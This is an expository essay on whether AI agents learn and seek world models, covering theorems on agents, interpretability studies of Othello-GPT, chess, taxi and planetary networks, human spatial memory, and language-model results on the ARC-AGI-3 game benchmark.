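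*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is competent at only some goals, one can construct a different model of the world under which the same choices would look just as competent. The choices therefore can't determine every probability. The paper argues that general agents are usually close to optimal only at critical points, so a guarantee should cover those points rather than the whole world. That seems a better description of people too. A courier may know exactly how often a drawbridge is up and have only a vague idea of the streets she never uses. The original theorem already allows some ignorance like this, because an event with a chance of one in a thousand would hardly affect any choice about ten tries.

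### A plan inside a model-free player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their version has four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no component for predicting the next position. However, its three layers each run three times before every move, which gives it some time in which it could plan.

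Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They trained probes with only 160 adjustable numbers to read these facts from the network's activity at that square. These did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed something not readily available in its input, as Li and colleagues require.

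Together, the answers for all the squares formed paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network began with a short route that looked promising but wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended some paths forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets, and worked on several at once. Bush and colleagues could alter these plans inside the network and steer the player into carrying out the new versions. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

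This is good evidence that the network contains and uses something that a model-free learner supposedly lacks. But the probes read only a forecast of what the player will do, which is less than a table of what would follow from any possible move. The rejected route suggests that the network also has some information about how boxes behave, although the evidence on how it evaluates routes comes mainly from inspecting examples. The player is also a weak system in List's sense, since it plays only Sokoban. It has one kind of goal, so the theorem doesn't explain why it plans. Bush and colleagues also note that players of this type do better at Sokoban than MuZero, so having a model built in is not always an advantage.

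### Weighing every computable world

AIXI is an ideal agent that depends on models as heavily as any agent could. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. A world whose program is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI discards worlds that contradict its experience and reduces the weight of worlds that made that experience unlikely. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining worlds, taking its own later choices into account.

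Suppose a program for a lock that flips at every press takes 20 bits, and one for a lock that flips at every second press takes 23. AIXI initially gives the first program eight times the weight of the second (2³ = 8). Once the door stays shut when the first program predicts that it will open, that program's weight drops to zero and the second's share of the total weight grows. AIXI would therefore cope with a lock that the system with the single digit cannot handle.

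AIXI contains models and uses them to choose its actions, but it is less clear whether it seeks them. It presses and pushes to learn about the lock only if it expects the knowledge to bring more reward, not out of curiosity. AIXI is also only an ideal, like Dobrev's policy that averages over all worlds, because no computer could carry out the calculation.

According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), all the agents previously proved optimal in such a wide range of worlds were model-based. One could take this as a sign that generality requires a model. The terminology is confusing because *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's own later account, calls a universal agent "model-free", meaning that it doesn't start with a bias towards one particular world.

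### An agent that predicts only its rewards

Kim and Lee's preprint describes an agent called AIQI that chooses actions by predicting their returns. An action's return is the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI bases each prediction on everything that has happened so far and combines many predictors, giving more weight to those that have been right. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random. It does not use a model in the usual sense, because it never predicts the next observation or works through a sequence of possible actions.

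For any tolerance ε, one can provably set up AIQI so that its expected return ends up within ε of the best possible, with probability 1, in every world in the class under consideration. AIXI doesn't meet this standard for tolerances below a quarter, because no agent that never acts at random can.

The proof requires the correct predictor to be among those that AIQI combines, a condition known as a grain of truth. But the returns depend on what AIQI does later, which depends on its predictions, so the correct predictor has to describe an agent that is using that same predictor. Theorists can resolve this circularity with an idealised device called a reflective oracle. AIQI is therefore about as far from a working machine as AIXI is. The proof also sets no limit on how long "eventually" might be.

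The result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Suppose AIQI gets a point each time the worn lock opens. It will learn to press the button whenever the lock is shut, and it would do the same if a press worked 20 per cent of the time instead of 70. Its choices don't reveal the probability, but the theorem never implied that they would, because it applies only to agents that can reach many different goals. (An engineer who could read AIQI's predicted returns might still work out the probability, since a lock that opens more often brings more points.)

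Suppose instead that AIQI receives a new goal at the start of each round and a reward for reaching it. If it became good enough at the researcher's ten-try goals, it would switch at *k* = 7, and she could recover the probability as before. She would use Cifuentes's version of the theorem, because AIQI sometimes acts at random. AIQI would have learned which opening move earns more reward for each *k* without predicting what the lock would do next, but its choices would still contain the model. This is compatible with Kim and Lee's claim, which is only that optimal behaviour doesn't require an *explicit* world model.

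Kim and Lee also prove that doing without an explicit model has a drawback. Suppose an agent has to learn good behaviour from a record of another agent's actions. If any agent can learn optimal behaviour from that record in the long run, AIXI can, but AIQI may fail, because it learns how much each action was worth to the agent that was recorded. If a beginner at chess follows a good bishop move with a blunder every time, AIQI will conclude from the games that the bishop move is bad. An agent with a model of chess could work out that the mistake came afterwards.

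## Networks trained on Othello games, taxi routes and orbits

The theorems about agents recover a model from choices alone, but researchers who have a neural network on their own computer can also read and change its internal activity. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello-GPT, a network that continues lists of moves in the board game Othello. Three of them later wrote the criteria, described in the first section, for whether a system contains a model. Othello-GPT is tiny by current standards, but much of the later research follows the paper's method.

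### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

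Othello-GPT received only the moves, each as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. Nothing in its input described the board or stated that square C4 lies next to B4. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The researchers also trained a copy on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences absent from its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

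The next step was to look for a representation of the board in the network's activity, which at each layer is a list of 512 numbers after each move. For a given square, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each of "black", "white" and "empty", then picks the option with the highest sum. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. A slightly more complex probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network, so its low error rate on Othello-GPT depended mostly on what Othello-GPT had learned.

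To test whether the network uses this board to choose moves, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the 512 numbers until the probe's output for E6, for example, changed from a white disc to a black one. They then let the network finish its calculation. If five moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's top five predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

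They repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The experiment shows that Othello-GPT contains a model of the board and uses it. The result for these positions is the most convincing part, because the training games contained no examples of what to play in them.

### Mine and yours

The probe that worked was still more complex than the criteria in the first section call for. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe was enough. They found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its color.

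This explains why the first linear probes failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move, so no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives the colour. Linear probes for black, white and empty classified about 75 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 per cent. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc on the network's internal board just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, which cut the errors in its predicted moves from 2.72 to 0.10.

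The network's record of the current board corresponds only to the digit that tracks the lock, not to the table of what each press does. But the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, which is part of how one state leads to the next. When researchers removed this signal for one disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped, though less cleanly than when they directly edited the network's record of the board.

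### One procedure or many local rules

A network could work out the board with a single general procedure for flipping discs or with a large collection of special cases. In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT concluded that special cases were more likely, though they couldn't rule out that the network also uses a general procedure. One neuron follows the rule that if A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. It doesn't react to the same pattern one row lower. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Hundreds of other neurons each detect arrangements of discs that make one move legal.

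Othello-GPT can't update a board after every move the way a person can. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would require as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. It has to work out the board from the whole list of moves each time. Overlapping local rules may be a good way to do so in so few layers, even if they may seem closer to the lock's list of ten entries than to its digit.

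Unlike the entries in the lock's list, the network's rules for Othello combine, so they cover positions it has never encountered, including positions that no legal game could reach. An untidy collection of rules can be a model if it covers the world well enough. The untidiness would matter if it left gaps, which may be the cause of the network's rare illegal predictions.

The network doesn't rely only on its internal board. In the second half of a game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so simpler clues may be enough. Yet editing the internal board late in the game changes the predicted moves almost as reliably as it does earlier, which suggests that the network has more than one way to find legal moves.

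The basic result has also been replicated in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and learned very similar features.

### Real games and hidden skill

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and the same methods worked poorly on a version trained on human games. Adam Karvonen suspected that there were too few human games, about 130,000, and trained the small chess network described earlier on 16 million. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that linear probes classified squares as empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for an untrained network.

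He then picked a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal board, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 41 per cent before the deletion to 92 per cent after it. The deletion also made the network's record of nearby pawns less distinct.

Karvonen found that the network also estimates how skilled the players are, which helps it predict their next moves. He could raise or lower this estimate using the same method he used to edit the board. In games that began with twenty random moves, raising it increased the network's win rate against the weakest level of the Stockfish engine from about 17 to 43 per cent. He suggests that the network had treated the random opening as a sign of poor players and so predicted poor moves. If so, someone who judged the network only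 by its results would have underrated how well it could play.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong engine that is given the board position as input. They found that the network represents good future moves as well as the present position, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on these representations of future moves.

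### Two routes to the same corner

Making legal moves almost every time can be weak evidence that a program has a model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

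The program succeeds because most positions in this game allow exactly the same next moves. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s implies that, for any two truly different states in such a game, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other. The shortest such sequence may be hundreds of moves long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

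Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. For example, one press and three presses both leave the original lock open, so a system that allows pushing the door after one press should also allow it after three. If two histories lead to different states, the network should capture which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

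They applied the tests to networks that learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or east, one for each intersection. One network learned from the shortest routes. A second learned from routes that would be shortest if traffic randomly changed each street's length. A third learned from random wandering.

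All three networks produced valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96 per cent of the time, and the first found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The last two columns of the table show how often each network still reached its destination when the researchers forced detours on it. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving a route to the destination.

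| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike | Arrives with 10% detours | Arrives with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| shortest with varying traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| random wandering | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 93% |

The first two networks show why a probe is too lax a test. A probe can read the taxi's location from their activity more than 90 per cent of the time, yet the next turns they predict as possible still depend on how the taxi got there. They therefore don't use the location information consistently, and when one turn in ten is forced, almost every journey fails.

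The third network is harder to judge. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map that its routes implied. They put the intersections in their true locations and added a false street only when a route made no sense without it. The map still contained many impossible streets. Some were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed bridges over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the network's false streets.

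But the same network also handles detours well. A taxi following its directions would still arrive 93 times out of 100 if forced to take the worst legal turn at half the intersections. So a system with a badly distorted map won't necessarily fail as soon as something unexpected happens. The test of whether the network treats two routes to the same place alike is very strict. It counts a continuation as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent, so a turn with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a difference. A single difference is enough to fail the pair.

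The training data mattered most for handling detours. Efficient routes contain few examples of what to do after a bad turn, while random routes contain many. The same thing happened in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed both tests and handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games did badly at both. Dobrev made a similar point about chess, arguing that a random player's games are better than an expert's for learning about the world.

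### Retraining a network that predicts planets

A second study asked what a network carries over to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, compare the question to the step from Johannes Kepler to Isaac Newton. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Newton found a law of gravity that explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. The force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a sun of mass *m*₂ at a distance *r* is proportional to

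*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The researchers trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a sun between half and five times as heavy as ours. The network received only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' next positions.

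They then retrained it briefly to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they provided the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger experiment with thousands of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to match the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass, and not on distance.

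A planet's path doesn't reveal its own mass if the sun is much heavier, so the task could have been impossible for a reason unrelated to the network. To allow for this, the researchers included two known forces from each solar system in the test, which left only the distance to vary within a system. A very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

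The experiment clearly shows that the network had not learned anything that made the law easy to pick up. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the network "applies different, seemingly nonsensical laws". A program that searches for formulas will return one even if the answers it receives follow no simple rule, so the five formulas may just be attempts to fit errors.

Vafa and colleagues also retrained networks on Othello, using 100 examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two orders of moves that lead to the same position. The type of network used in Othello-GPT did so no more consistently than an untrained one. Networks seemed instead to group boards that allow the same next moves. When one type of network was retrained to output the whole board, it often produced a board that had discs on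 the wrong squares but allowed exactly the right set of legal moves.

That is consistent with the experiments in which changing the internal board changed the moves, because a network can use a board for one purpose without relying on it when it learns something else. The board was also of some use for new tasks. When the task was to identify which colour had more discs, earlier training on game records raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent.

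### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the planet network failed because of how its designers had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network an arbitrary symbol for each, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly put the intervals in order, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

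The researchers gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until a predicted planet flew off to infinity or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the networks to recover from such errors. Predictions improved, but Newton's force still didn't appear clearly in the networks' activity. Instead, the researchers found the length, width and direction of the orbit's ellipse there. Given 100 past positions, the network seemed to work much as Kepler would have, by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it.

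The force appeared once they limited the network to the last two positions. If Δ*t* is the time between observations and *GM* measures the strength of the sun's pull, Newton's law gives approximately

next = 2 × current − previous − (*GM* Δ*t*² / *r*³) × current

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, and has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The first two terms put it next at (1.020, 0.199), straight ahead. The last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which brings the planet back onto the circle at (0.980, 0.199). This calculation needs only two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse by its shape.

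In the network with the short memory, a linear probe accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force, compared with about 90 per cent in the network with the long memory. The parameters of the ellipse were easier to read from the network with the long memory. Other researchers had recovered Newton's law of gravitation with a neural network in 2023, but they had built his laws of motion into it. Liu and colleagues made only the much more general assumption that the near future depends on the very recent past.

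Their success is still limited to a narrower problem, because the sun had the same mass in all their simulations, while in the original study it varied tenfold. Working out a sun's mass takes at least three positions, enough to show how sharply the path bends, so a network that remembers only two could not have solved the original problem. They also relied on probes, and did not edit the force represented inside the network or retrain it to report forces.

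The network with the long memory made more accurate predictions than the Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newton's approach would do better in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, since an ellipse is of little help when a second large planet pulls the first one off course.

A criterion that required a system to find Newton's law would be too demanding, because everyone before Newton, including Kepler, would fail it. Vafa and colleagues set an easier test, which the original network still failed. They gave it examples of the force and checked whether it could continue the pattern. Someone with Kepler's model would know the planet's distance from the sun at every moment, and from a table of distances and forces might well notice that doubling the distance divides the force by four.

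### What is known about large models

Researchers can seldom examine the internal activity of the largest language models, because only the companies that own them have access to it. They have probed smaller public models for more than board positions. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from Llama 2's internal activity as it processed the cities' names. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not whether or how the model uses it.

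Vafa and colleagues therefore tested three large models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only by their answers. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force on it at ten of those times, and the model had to fill in the other 440 values. The instructions said that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin but not that the values were forces.

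In the paper's printed example, the first known number is 0.0000291, at a point whose squared distance from the sun is about 728. Multiplying the two gives 0.0212. If the numbers are gravitational forces, this product should be the same at every point, so at the last point, where the squared distance is about 657, the answer should be 0.0212 ÷ 657, or 0.0000323. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models, yet most of their answers were poor.

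This small experiment used five solar systems, and it tested whether the models would recognise an unlabelled quantity as much as whether they could use the law. All three models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in a set, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it usually accepted different further clues after each. Neither result is good evidence about the best models now.

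### Triangles with too many degrees

Keyon Vafa, who led both the taxi and the planet studies, wants a system's knowledge to be consistent. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, he complains that the taxi network in effect gives him one map of Manhattan when he turns right and a completely different one when he turns left. He also finds it hard to imagine artificial general intelligence without a good world model.

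People's knowledge of places isn't always consistent either. Some of their mistakes are errors that a map could contain. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked students in San Diego for the direction of Reno, Nevada. Reno is north-west of San Diego, but the students tended to place it north-east, presumably because Nevada lies east of California.

Other mistakes could not be drawn on any flat map. In 1983, Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked people who knew Cambridge, in England, to estimate the angles between familiar streets that formed triangles. Their estimates were biased towards 90 degrees, so the estimates for the three angles of a triangle added up to more than 180 degrees.

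William Warren and colleagues went further in 2017 with a virtual maze that people explored on foot while wearing a headset. It contained two "wormholes" that moved and turned walkers to another part of the maze, generally without their noticing. When the researchers later asked them to walk directly to something they remembered, they set off in directions that matched the routes they had learned, although no flat map could have contained all those routes. Warren and colleagues concluded that people learn something more like a network of places, with rough distances and angles for the paths between them, than like a map.

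It is too demanding to require that a system's knowledge be enough for someone to draw one consistent map, because many competent adults would fail that test. The impossible streets in the taxi network's map are therefore not enough to show that it has no model of Manhattan.

These findings are a weaker objection to the test of whether a system treats a place the same way whichever route led there, because that test depends on which turns are possible from a corner, not on angles or distances. A woman who knows her neighbourhood can say which streets lead away from a corner whichever way she came. But she can also look around when she gets there, as Brooks's robots did, while the taxi networks receive only a list of turns. If somebody read her sixty turns over the telephone, she would probably lose track of where she was long before the end.

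It would be fairer to require that a system can recover after a wrong turn, as most people can in a town they know. The network trained on random wandering can do this, but the two trained on shortest routes can't. The requirement is still too lax as a criterion for strength, because the network that meets it can only give directions in Manhattan.

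## Games that come without instructions

Researchers chose the routes the taxi networks learned from, and the networks had stopped learning before anyone tested them. To find out whether a system seeks a model, a tester has to put it in an unfamiliar world and let it choose its own experiments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet founded, built a benchmark, or standard test, of 135 small video games that come without instructions, and released it in March 2026 as ARC-AGI-3. Anyone can play 25 of the games, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't prepare for them. The games are a practical test of Dobrev's idea that a strong system tries to understand its world.

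### What the player sees

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt only explains how to reply. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

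The player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. The system at the lock knew its goal was to get through the door, but here the player starts with neither the goal nor the table of states and actions. *VISTA* (2026) points out that it may also have to infer hidden states. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the games require only very basic knowledge, for instance that objects persist and collide. Random play almost never succeeds, except on some easy opening levels.

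Each level's score compares the player's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among people who completed the level:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 50 gets 4 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline and gives a small bonus for beating it. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the last level has six times the weight of the first. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience of the game a player needs to learn how it works and win.

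A low score doesn't show whether a player failed to find the rules or failed to use them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based discovery games, helps to separate the two by comparing how far a model gets with and without being told the rules.

### A bucket and some paint

One of the public games has the code name cd82. One key rotates a container, and another dips it in paint. The container's orientation determines which side takes the colour. The player has to recreate a small picture in the top left corner.

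A sensible player might begin by pressing each key once to see what it does. After finding the key for paint, it could rotate the container, dip it again and compare the results. It would then have a model, as the first section defines it. The state is the container's orientation and the colours on it so far, and the model gives the next state after a rotation or a dip. But the model doesn't show which pattern of colours to aim for. The player has to guess that the picture in the corner is the target, then work out which rotations and dips will reproduce it.

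ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two language models from early 2026 went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but it didn't see how these effects of the keys related to the target. It never combined them into a plan and scored zero. ARC Prize calls this most common kind of failure "true local effect, false world model". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 interpreted the game in terms of others it knew, including Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with colour.

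An AI can also win a level without understanding it. In another game, ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required the player to match shapes and push things, and Opus never recovered. Winning one level is therefore weak evidence that an AI has a correct model of the game, but later levels usually expose a false model because they add new demands.

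### From half a per cent to a hundred

ARC Prize says people can solve all the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level without training, not that most people could. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Language models started far below that but improved quickly. The table gives scores on 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the game.

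| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The March score comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the second July score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Astra's. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It lists Astra at 99.95 per cent, so the later scores are probably best compared with Astra's higher result.

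With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a system that solved the games would need many more actions than people to explore them, which is still true of brute-force programs.

Some recent models still do poorly at these games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's older test, in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples that the designers provide. It scored 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Being able to infer a rule from supplied examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find useful examples itself.

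### The network and its notes

Astra's scores under the two harnesses differ by 37 points, although the network is the same. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a harness can control what a model remembers, which tools it has and how it plans. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

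OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair. It has since decided to report both kinds of score.

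TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits Astra's higher score to the software. It notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best score with the Standard harness. This shows how much memory matters in these games, but the title overstates the software's role. The network also made a large difference, since Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. Even with its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

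What it means for a system to seek a model depends partly on where the system stores what it learns. MuZero's learning program stored what it found in the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Astra's weights don't change during a game, so whatever it discovers about an unfamiliar game has to be kept in the record that the harness passes back to it. Without that record, it would start again at every turn.

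ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation for rules, positions and plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Anyone who learns the notation can follow these notes, whereas researchers needed probes to find the board inside Othello-GPT. Researchers could also change "west" to "east" and see whether Astra's next move changed. The private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is harder to study because ARC Prize can't see it, so the better score comes with less evidence about the world model behind it.

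In another setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights, predict the guards' patrols and compare predictions with what happened. Part of its model of the maze was therefore in software outside the network. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other systems that work this way, such as Tycho, whose developers report a score of 100 per cent on the public games. Tycho can delegate building an executable model of the game to a separate component, which tests the model against the evidence.

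The network and its notes together seem to have the model, since neither would be enough alone. Which of them sought it depends on what the harness contributes. A detective who forgets everything overnight couldn't solve a case without her notebook, but she decides whom to question and what to write down. A harness that only stores and returns a network's notes is like the notebook, so the network did the seeking.

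When people put their own discoveries into a harness, some of the credit for the resulting score belongs to them. In one variant of a public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In a different game, it scored 0 per cent with or without that harness. The foundation's paper concludes that scores achieved with such harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because the success doesn't carry over to games the harness designers haven't seen.

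### Exploring without a score

An ARC-AGI-3 player can stop exploring as soon as it knows enough to win, so a high score doesn't show that it understands the rest of the game. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates exploration from the test. Its procedure, WorldTest, first lets a player explore a world for as long as it chooses, without any reward, and return to the starting state at any time. The researchers then test the player in an altered version of that world.

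Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with three tests for each:

- The player watches a sequence of pictures with parts covered up, then chooses which of six options belongs in the hidden part of the last picture.
- The rules change while the player is acting, and it has to identify the earliest moment at which they changed.
- The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, with no way to start again.

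The repaired lock from the first section would suit the test of changed rules, and the system with the single digit would fail it.

Warrier and colleagues gave these 129 problems to 517 people and five language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than the models in every world and on every type of test, and came close to full marks. The human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of twenty attempts, roughly the fourth best, so it represents a fairly strong performer. The researchers chose this measure because many online participants make little effort. The models had only one attempt at each problem.

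People also explored differently from the models. They reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. Their overlap averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to find out what the change does. People also spent more of their actions waiting, which can show what a world does by itself. But some of that waiting may not have been deliberate, because the worlds kept moving when a person hesitated but paused while a model was thinking.

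The models also often kept predicting from a rule even when they had identified new observations that contradicted it. More computing helped in only 25 of the worlds. Warrier and colleagues don't claim that resetting caused people's better scores, because they didn't test people who couldn't reset. All five models are much older than Astra, which wrote a program to check its own predictions.

### Being told to explore

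Both benchmarks are set up so that the player explores. ARC-AGI-3's prompt sets a goal that the player can't reach without finding the rules. WorldTest has a separate stage for exploration, and the player learns beforehand what type of test will follow. Some harnesses prompt exploration more directly. Retrodict, for example, a system on the community leaderboard, must check each proposed rule against the recorded history before it takes another action in the game.

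Self-started exploration would begin without anyone telling the system that there is something to discover. Suppose a system's only job is to assign berths in a harbour, and ships keep arriving later than it predicts. It could keep issuing its usual timetable, but instead it checks whether a sandbank has moved.

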